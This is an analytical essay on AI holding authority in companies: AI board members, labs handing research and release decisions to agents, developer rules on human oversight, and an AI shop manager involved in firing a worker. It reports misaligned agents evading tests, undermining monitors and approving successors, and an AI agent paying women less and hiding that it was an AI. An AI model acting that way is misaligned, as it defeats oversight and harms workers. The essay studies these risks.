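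Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) avoided that problem in 2024 by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer without a vote. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites IHC as an example of a company experimenting with AI board observers.

A system can have power over a board's decisions without being a director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL had no legal standing as a director, but the human members agreed not to make investments that it did not support, which amounted to a veto. In the Moelis case, Laster reasoned that someone who can veto nearly everything a board proposes really makes the decisions.

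Most boards give AI a smaller role. Lloyds Banking Group has an agent that helps directors plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings, and a director at another company asks an AI to argue against every acquisition. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that some boards have given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this is very uncommon. Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and nearly half of the directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep. The firm sells AI software to boards, but its chief executive, Pippa Begg, called giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

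Delaware law leaves more room for an AI chief executive than for an AI director. Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board define an officer's duties, and it does not expressly require officers to be natural persons. But it is written as if an officer is a person who can sign documents and resign, so it is safer for a human to hold the office while an AI agent does the work.

NetDragon, a Chinese games company, appointed a virtual executive named Tang Yu as a rotating chief executive, according to PYMNTS. Skyfall planned in July to buy a business and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations there. Under *Grimes*, a Delaware board could probably delegate all five functions if it stayed free to overrule or replace the AI.

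### State bills against AI officers

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469* (2025), would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. This is broader than Delaware's rule, which covers only directors of corporations, and it would rule out an Ohio version of Delaware's AI-managed company. The bill makes no exception for a system that proves reliable, but it would not stop a human chief executive from doing whatever an AI recommended.

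The ban is part of a wider bill that would declare AI nonsentient, deny it legal personhood, and bar it from owning property or marrying. Owners or users would be responsible for harm their AI causes, and calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse them.

Between 21 October and 13 November 2025, a House committee held three hearings on the bill, at which the industry group TechNet opposed it. In July 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) page listed no later hearing. The bill will lapse when the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026 unless both chambers pass it. A similar Missouri bill introduced in 2025 did not become law. Laws in Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood but do not address whether AI can hold office in a company.

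### Why a director must be human

The usual explanation for requiring human directors is liability. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is fit to serve. Courts can order human directors to pay damages and, in some cases, ban or imprison them.

But Delaware also bars companies from serving as directors, even though a company can pay damages and often has more money than a person. In "Boards-R-Us" (2014), the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that firms should be allowed to provide board services. If an AI's owner or insurer had to pay for its mistakes, shareholders might recover more than they could from a careless human director whom the company's charter excuses from paying. The ability to collect damages therefore does not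 fully justify requiring human directors, although software cannot be imprisoned as a person can.

A director's judgment is also personal. Shareholders elect particular people, and under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate further. This is a good reason to bar elected directors from sending a substitute, human or machine. It does not explain why shareholders may not elect a machine, since they would then be choosing the machine's own judgment.

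Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. An AI would not steer contracts to relatives, but it might favour its supplier or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Both risks are capability reasons for requiring human directors. Fagan argues that loyalty and care will matter less in a fully automated business, where the manager would resemble a trustee who protects property. But he thinks managers' discretion will remain valuable while companies face unforeseeable changes.

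The rule that directors be human probably exists partly out of habit. The legal term "natural person" distinguishes people from companies, and the legislators who chose it were not deciding what to do about software.

Some scholars expect the rule to be dropped. In "Corporate Management in the Age of AI" (2019), Martin Petrin predicted that AI would move from assisting directors to replacing them, and that one system might eventually do the work of both board and management. Florian Möslein's "Robots in the Boardroom" (2018) examined how company law, written for human directors, would have to adapt. One practical argument for such a change is that an outside director may spend only a few weeks a year on a company, whereas an AI could read all the company's records and would not get its seat through friendship with the chief executive.

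Freebairn doubts that a board could test whether an algorithm's answer is right, and worries about groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. The danger would be greater if many boards used copies of one model, because they could all make the same mistake. Better testing and a variety of models could reduce both problems.

John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, in "Self-Driving Corporations?" (2020), drew attention to the goals that people would set for AI-run companies. A board has to choose between dividends now and growth later, or between higher profits and better treatment of staff. Accurate forecasts would inform these choices but not settle them. Someone with authority must make them, but that could be the shareholders, who might set the goals and leave the rest to an AI board.

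### Who could waive the rule

Shareholders have the right to vote on charters, mergers and dissolution, and the board has the authority to manage. It is harder to say who has a right to human directors. If shareholders held that right, they could presumably waive it, but Delaware does not let them, even when they all agree. The rule seems instead to protect creditors, employees and a wider public that wants someone to answer for what a company does.

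Shareholders may still be able to get around the requirement that directors be human. Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons" and does not require them to be natural persons, so a company might qualify. Shareholders do not have to be human either, so an AI-run company could buy shares and use section 122(18) to obtain vetoes like Ken Moelis's. The directors would all still be human, but they could do little without the AI's consent.

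Human directors still make the decision, because they can reject all of an AI's proposals and choose something else. Shareholders mostly have only a veto, because the board must normally propose a merger or a new charter before shareholders can vote on it.

If AI came to manage better than any human, the natural-person rule would stay in force until legislators changed it, because it contains no test of ability. But much of the case for it would weaken. Proof that an AI was loyal would answer one concern, and insurance could cover damages. The remaining reason for the rule would be the public's wish to have a person whom a court can punish. Shareholders' votes do not depend on anyone's skill at management, so even an AI that could price a merger perfectly would still need approval from the people whose shares it proposed to exchange.

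## Training, release and oversight decisions at AI companies

A Delaware board could probably let an AI agent run pricing or marketing if the directors stayed free to overrule it. The same reasoning would apply to decisions that only an AI developer faces, such as whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, and how closely to watch the agents that built it. Company law has no special rule for these decisions, and people still make them mostly because the companies have chosen not to delegate them to AI.

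In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe how AI companies are delegating research and development to agents working inside the company. They call this process *Handoff*. It will be complete when agents develop their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes the work. According to the paper, the companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

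### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

Handoff has three parts. Agents can take over the *execution* of research, such as writing code and preparing training data; *review*, which means checking other agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour; and *decision-making*, which means choosing what to research and approving major steps.

Execution is the part of AI development that companies have delegated most to AI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. The share of work that AI leads is more informative. An AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while humans supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,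 published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. Because a model did the grading, the exact share may be somewhat off, but a small bias would not explain such a large rise.

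The figure is also weak evidence about who makes the important decisions. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. In their detailed account, they write more cautiously that decision-making is the least advanced part of Handoff and that humans still approve the consequential steps. The definition of "leads" fits this account better, because humans approve the results of the work that Claude leads.

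People already review very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and the company's August 2026 risk report says that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the software flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A March 2026 account of OpenAI's monitoring implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reached further review.

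Oversight can be good even when people review only a small share of the activity. A bank's staff look at very few card payments, and customers mostly care whether the bank catches fraud. But neither AI company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the software misses.

Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. In one project Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, agents designed every experiment, and humans contributed little except the overall direction. The agents had therefore already taken over part of direction-setting as Pistillo and colleagues define it.

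Authorization means making *go/no-go decisions*, which approve or refuse a step that is costly or hard to reverse. These decisions take up a larger share of a project's time as agents speed up the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 for work that agents could do and 20 for human approvals. Dropping the approvals would save a fifth of the time. If agents become ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and approvals account for 71% of it. Dropping them would then make the project three and a half times faster. A company whose rivals had already dropped them would find it hard not to do the same.

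### Decisions to reserve and how to check them

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies say which go/no-go decisions they will keep for humans. Their examples include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside the company or releasing it outside
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- shutting down agents or training runs
- pausing or delaying development because of a risk assessment
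- retiring or replacing a model

Shutdown differs from the other decisions because humans may need the power to stop an agent without needing to be the only ones who have it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An AI monitor with authority to stop the run might have ended it sooner. Letting an agent refuse a human's order to stop is dangerous because the company could then no longer take back the authority it had delegated.

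Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose three things about authorization:

1. *Which decisions are reserved.* They would like the US government's AI standards centre, CAISSI, to develop a reporting standard, and they suggest a common list of decisions so that outsiders can compare companies.
2. *How the company ensures that people use their own judgment.* It could plant flawed proposals among the agents' real ones and count how many the responsible people override. If they overrode 6 out of 20, the score would be 30%.
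3. *Any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway*, whether by accident or on purpose.

The planted proposals would help detect rubber-stamping, although people who suspect a test may take more care than usual. American airport security already uses a similar method, inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds.

But the score would measure only how well people catch errors. Suppose agents propose a sound plan to train a model for drug discovery, but the company's leaders would rather spend the money on education. If the decision is theirs by right, they can refuse the plan even though nothing is wrong with it. A test built from flawed proposals could not show whether they still feel free to do that.

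### What the companies have committed to

No frontier company has yet made clear which decisions it will reserve for humans. Anthropic came closest on 2 November 2026, when it amended its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. Pistillo and colleagues report that the amendment says Anthropic is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but does not specify which decisions.

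*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the same amendment warned that Anthropic might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the earlier pace, into one. On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company plans at that point to record critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports. These measures would help people see what agents are doing, but none reserves a particular decision for a human.

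Published measurements of automation do not automatically lead to limits on it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed metrics that include one for the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that two companies, one of them Anthropic, have proposed no thresholds at which such metrics would trigger limits. Without thresholds, a company could report a steadily rising figure and not have to act on it.

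Under current safety frameworks, senior staff and board committees sign off. Pistillo and colleagues mention chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and Responsible Scaling Officers, who oversee Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Management still chooses what to build.

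The companies can change these arrangements themselves. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and three successive versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The policy creates no legal disability in Hohfeld's sense, so a company that let an agent approve a release would at most have broken its own rule. Making such approvals legally void would help less than voiding a machine's appointment as a director, because a court cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

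### What developers tell their models about human authority

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and these give reasons for human control.

In a new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first during the current period of AI development, which mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. The main reason, a temporary one, is that training is imperfect, so Claude could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic writes that it would not need to give safety this priority if it were confident that Claude would defy humans only when that was right. It expects to allow Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

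Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's overseers disagree. Anthropic's reasons are that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and that it would be dangerous for a model to choose its own overseer. It does not claim this authority on the basis of its own wisdom. The argument from responsibility would apply even if Claude had better judgment than Anthropic's staff. It could stop applying if the law made someone else responsible, so it supports whoever has lawful authority rather than Anthropic in particular.

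In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI stated as a basic principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. The principle has no time limit and does not depend on how well a model makes decisions. OpenAI also tells its models not to try to benefit humanity directly unless instructed to, even if they have excellent ideas for doing so. Yet the risks the Spec is meant to reduce include misaligned goals and execution errors, which better models could also reduce.

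Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, has the firmest rule. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by working around the rules. Since control ranks above capability, a more capable model would have no better claim to act alone. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also defended human control as a precaution, arguing that firms should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might err or be compromised. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide its models from 2027.

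These documents mostly restrict a model from taking authority and do much less to stop the company from giving it authority. If Anthropic's leaders appointed Claude to approve training runs, Claude could accept without resisting anyone's oversight. The constitution does address Anthropic's own conduct. It treats irrevocable grants of high-stakes power to AI as a much larger step than ordinary autonomy, and one to avoid for now where possible, but an appointment that the leaders could cancel the next morning would not be irrevocable.

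### Human approval "regardless of how capable"

Pistillo and colleagues want to know which decisions the companies will keep with humans "regardless of how capable AI agents become". Although that wording suggests a claim of right, which would hold however much AI improved, every harm they describe depends on agents being *misaligned*, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Such an agent might waste the resources meant for safety research or approve a dangerous release. Most of this case for human control would therefore no longer apply if companies could prove that their agents were aligned.

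An agent can be capable, in the sense of skilled, without being trustworthy, just as an embezzler can be an excellent accountant. It could therefore become much better at running a research programme without giving anyone more reason to let it authorize one. More skill may even make trust harder to establish, because models are getting better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a model they had deliberately trained to be misaligned, which standard alignment tests could not distinguish from the company's ordinary models.

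Errors could also compound, according to the argument from unverified trust. A misaligned agent that approved its successor's training could pass its goals on to a more capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that misaligned systems doing safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A company can usually dismiss a bad executive and repair the damage, but it may be unable to repair a training mistake that carries over into every later model, including the ones that check the others.

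This is a strong reason to keep go/no-go decisions with humans today. But like other doubts about trust, it is a reason about capability. Keeping these decisions with humans "regardless of how capable" AI becomes is therefore a precaution until someone can verify alignment, and it remains a precaution even if nobody ever does.

The decision to weaken oversight may be an exception. An AI agent that decides how closely humans should watch AI agents is judging its own case, which courts bar judges from doing even when they would be fair. But this rule excludes only interested parties, so it need not exclude every AI. An independent system with no stake in the decision could satisfy it, as long as it was not another copy of the same model.

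### Handing over to an AI that has earned trust

If humans keep these decisions as a precaution, someone should say when that precaution ends. In "How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?" (2025), published on Redwood Research's blog, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents. They could hand over the work once the agents were at least as able as human experts and trustworthy enough to do it, and could gather evidence for this while humans still understood much of what the agents did. The agents would then face the harder problem of keeping their own successors safe, so humans would not have to work out how to control a vastly superhuman system.

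An advantage of this plan is that it accounts for human limits. If research moves so fast that the people in charge no longer understand it, their approval protects nobody. In one experiment, agents were already able to steer researchers' choices. Chan and colleagues define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets, and explain that automation could narrow or widen it. AI systems leave more detailed records than human researchers do, and might make fewer mistakes. If trustworthy agents were clearly better at spotting a dangerous release, insisting on a worse human decision could lead to deaths.

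Clymer and the Apollo researchers would both want evidence before a transfer, so they disagree less than it may seem. It is hard to say what evidence would be enough, because good conduct on tasks that humans can check does not prove good conduct on tasks they cannot. The decision to trust the agents is also a go/no-go decision that no untrusted agent should make. A company in a race would be a poor judge of its own evidence, and outsiders may struggle to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the nonprofit evaluator had found most informative.

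If overwhelming evidence showed that a company's agents make release decisions well, the company might have no safety reason to keep those decisions from them. That would still leave open whether the agents have the right to decide. Similarly, people whose homes a dam will flood may still ask who decided to build it, even if an engineer has proved that it will hold.

### The public's claim

The owners of an AI company have a right to decide how to spend its money, so they could let an agent choose the next training run, much as the owner of the bookshop could let one choose what to sell. But a release can affect people who never dealt with the company, through lost jobs, new weapons or a change in who holds power. If those people have a right to a say in the release, the company cannot waive that right for them.

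Some of the evidence for such a claim is again about safety. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that the letter urged Washington to back international work to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were worried about dangerous acceleration, a concern that better evidence could in principle relieve. Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder, argued for an option to slow down partly for the sake of alignment research, but also because "societal structures" need time to keep up. Even perfectly aligned AI could move faster than courts, schools and elections can adjust.

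The risk of concentrated power is another reason to keep humans involved in these decisions, even if AI systems are well aligned. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could control the development and release of dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. Today a leader with a reckless plan needs the cooperation of many employees, who can object or resign. Replacing those employees with AI agents that obey the leader would remove that check.

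Human approval inside the company does not answer this worry, and may make it worse. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust set up to help govern it. Reserving release decisions for humans there would in practice reserve them for a few people whom the public did not choose. A court could at least hold those people responsible, but that does not mean they would be acting on the public's behalf.

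The objection to giving the public a say in these decisions is that companies have always introduced technologies, such as the smartphone, without asking everyone affected. This is a good argument against requiring public consent for every model, and most releases probably do not need it. It is a weaker argument against giving the public power to set conditions on the few decisions that could cause widespread and irreversible harm, as governments already do for nuclear plants and new medicines. The American public currently has little information to guide its use of such a power. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details of the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

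The public's role in these decisions would usually be to review or veto them. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give officials emergency powers: the FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An official with such powers could stop a dangerous project but would not choose what the company trains next. Company leaders now have full control over these decisions, but they may have little more than a veto once AI agents set the research agenda and draft every proposal.

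If AI came to decide better than any human and people could verify it, AI companies would no longer have safety reasons to keep humans approving training runs and releases. Owners could still choose what to build or delegate that choice, but they would need to keep the power to stop their agents. The public would still have a claim to a say over releases that affect everyone, but a human would not have to approve each one. A legislature could set the conditions and let a trusted AI check whether a model met them, as long as the legislature could take that job back.

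## Hiring, firing and other decisions about individual people

A dismissal mostly affects one person, while the release of an AI model affects the public. The person being dismissed may have a personal claim to a decision made by a human. In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that an AI agent had taken part in a dismissal decision at Andon Market, the company's experimental shop in San Francisco.

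### The dismissal at Andon Market

In April, Andon Labs gave the agent, a version of Claude called Luna, a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop and hire staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes the attendance policy in the employee handbook that Luna wrote. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late on a shift when no one else was on duty. Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

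Luna had lost track of the handbook. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months. But Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of *TIME*'s report, says that Luna told employees not to worry about being late. Luna may have done both, since it logged some late arrivals and ignored others.

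A member of Andon Labs' staff eventually asked Luna to find the handbook. Employment Practices Solutions recounts that Luna then noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that the worker had already received several warnings offline, mentioned other problems on the worker's shifts, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this. The Next Web reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna handled informing the worker and the other staff.

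The headline of Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, therefore overstates Luna's responsibility. Luna first chose a warning, with its own rules available to it. It changed its recommendation after a human supplied new facts and asked what Andon Labs itself called a leading question. The AI may have approved what a manager had in mind, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a manager will approve whatever an AI proposes.

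Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same leading question, they partly measured how readily each model follows a suggestion.

Luna's forgetfulness is a capability problem, and engineers may already have reduced it. The Star reports that the model behind the dismissal was Claude Opus 4.8. By December, a photograph on the page for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed the shop's tablet labelled Claude Fable 5.2. A better memory would not necessarily have helped the worker. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks a human manager would have acted much earlier, and an agent that remembered its handbook might have done the same. Such an agent would also have warned the worker sooner, which might have saved the job.

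This doesn't settle whether Luna should have the power to fire anyone. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff, and it promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. But its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls the safety that comes from having humans in the loop "a mirage". The two statements are consistent only if the promise is temporary or if human review is meant to protect something other than safety.

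Luna makes many smaller decisions about its staff without review. A blog post in its voice, *On Running a Real Business*, lists changes to employees' schedules among the things no human approved first. *Success* reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. Luna also offered some applicants jobs after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes told them it was an AI only if they asked. An applicant whom Luna wrongly rejects loses a job too, but may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

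### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

The dismissed worker had little legal protection against a decision by an AI. Employment in California is generally *at will*, which means an employer can end it without giving a reason. Employers still may not discriminate, whether or not they use software. *From Hire to Fire* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty sued the maker of a hiring platform after more than a hundred rejections, and a court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action. Such a claim is about a tool's unequal effects, so it would fail if the tool had none, even if no human ever read an application.

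State senator Jerry McNerney tried to require human oversight of promotion, demotion, discipline and firing through his "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7 (Fortune, 2025). Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it in September 2025. The final version would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied primarily on one would have needed a human to review its output along with other evidence, such as personnel files and witness statements.

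Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared some of McNerney's concerns but objected that the bill imposed notice requirements even on harmless tools and restricted employers too broadly. He also pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency. McNerney introduced a revised bill, SB 947, in 2026.

The privacy agency's rules cover larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as dismissal. From January 2027, these businesses must tell workers about the technology and let them opt out of it. They need not offer the opt-out if a worker can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules therefore do more to give workers access to a human than to ensure that a human makes the decision.

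### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal plainly has such effects, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as another example.

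The idea predates modern AI. A 1978 French law barred public bodies and private firms from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on a computer profile, with no exception for accurate profiles.

Article 22 does have exceptions. An employer may use a fully automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards
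- the person explicitly consents

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. National legislators choose the safeguards under the second exception. Extra limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm falls under these rules. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers on its own. European data-protection authorities accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need software to shortlist candidates. A café hiring one barista would struggle to show the same need. Applicants' consent would hardly help, because the authorities doubt that people can freely refuse a current or prospective employer.

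An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to disclose it.

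By the same reasoning, if a manager almost always follows an AI agent's recommendation to dismiss someone, the recommendation could itself count as the decision that Article 22 covers. This is less certain within one company, because the gap that worried the court arose between two companies. The ruling does not forbid managers to consult an AI. A manager who investigates the lateness, hears the worker and then agrees with the agent has still made a decision.

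In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more directly, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its employees, not its software, had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions and Ola to disclose more about its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles. A lower court had already ruled in 2021 that Ola made automated decisions when its software docked drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid, so the protection can also cover penalties much less severe than dismissal.

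In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The new text would state when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer could then argue more easily that its contracts with staff justify automated dismissals, although the worker could still ask for human intervention. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it.

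Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, as long as the person affected can learn about the decision, respond to it and have a human intervene.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through companies such as Uber. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equal harm. There is no exception for consent, necessity or the accuracy of the system. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

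The platform must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override its systems, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers are entitled to have a human decide on a suspension or termination and to receive written reasons. They may also ask for a human review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

But the directive covers only digital labour platforms, which organize work that customers request electronically. It protects a driver for a ride-hailing app, but a barista at Andon Labs' café, whose manager is an AI agent, probably has only the protection of Article 22. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers, including a requirement that humans decide on dismissals.

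Accuracy is only part of the case for such rules. De Stefano (2025) argues that algorithmic systems amplify managers' powers and make their decisions hard to scrutinize or contest. A more accurate system could increase that power, for example by detecting every minute of lateness that a human supervisor would have missed or let pass. Employers could still ask why this calls for a human decision rather than a shorter list of punishable conduct.

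### Why someone might be owed a human decision

The philosopher Susienka bases a right to a human decision on recognition and dignity. On this kind of view, a worker who loses a job is owed both the correct result and recognition as a person whose life the decision will upset, and only another person can give that recognition.

However, many human managers dismiss people by text message, and some workers might prefer a patient machine. One of Andon Market's remaining employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. A defender of the right can reply that a cold manager wrongs the worker by withholding respect that the manager could have given. If software cannot give that respect, an employer who leaves the decision to software has decided in advance that the worker will not get it. This reply holds only if AI agents cannot recognize people in the relevant sense,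 which philosophers may come to dispute.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be able to stand in the place of those they judge, regardless of how they treat them. A juror who convicts a neighbour lives under the same criminal law and could one day be the defendant. An AI could apply that law accurately, but it could never go to prison under it as a juror could.

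The argument is about criminal justice, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to employment. A shop manager can lose a job and may know what it is like to miss a rent payment. The shop's owner cannot be dismissed, yet few people think owners should not dismiss staff. Citizens judge one another as equals under a common law, but an employer has authority over employees from the start.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses answerability in "The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law" (2023). A human decision-maker can explain a decision, defend it and take responsibility for it. An AI agent can explain a decision, often more fully than a busy manager would, but if the explanation is wrong, the agent cannot apologize sincerely, pay compensation or lose its position in any way that matters to the worker.

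The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system, which set off a series of automated steps. His managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The article attributes the mistake to a crude system and argues that real AI could have avoided it. That may be right, but a better system would not have given his managers the power to correct later mistakes.

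Answerability does not clearly require a human to make the initial decision. A manager could take responsibility for an AI agent's decision to dismiss someone after examining it and choosing to stand by it. Answerability therefore supports at least having a human who can review and reverse the dismissal, which would be enough for people who care mainly that somebody must defend what happened to them.

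### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine decision

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a general right to a human decision is well justified. He finds that the usual reasons for it do not clearly distinguish humans from machines. Human decisions are often inaccurate, biased and inconsistent. People cannot always say why they decided as they did, so their stated reasons may be no more reliable than a machine's. Adding a human to an automated process can also bring back the errors that automation removed.

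Huq suggests that a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* might be better. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If software gives each of 100 workers a 60% chance of being late again, about 60 of them should be. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include standards of due process, privacy and equality.

These standards can conflict. Suppose software scores 100 workers at each of a shop's two branches, giving each worker either a 60% or a 10% chance of repeated lateness. The scores are calibrated at both branches. The city branch has poor bus services, so half its workers will be late again, compared with a fifth at the suburban branch.

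| | City branch | Suburban branch |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who will be late again | 50 | 20 |
| Workers scored at 60% | 80 | 20 |
| Of those, workers who will be punctual | 32 | 8 |
| All punctual workers | 50 | 80 |
| Share of punctual workers scored at 60% | 64% | 10% |

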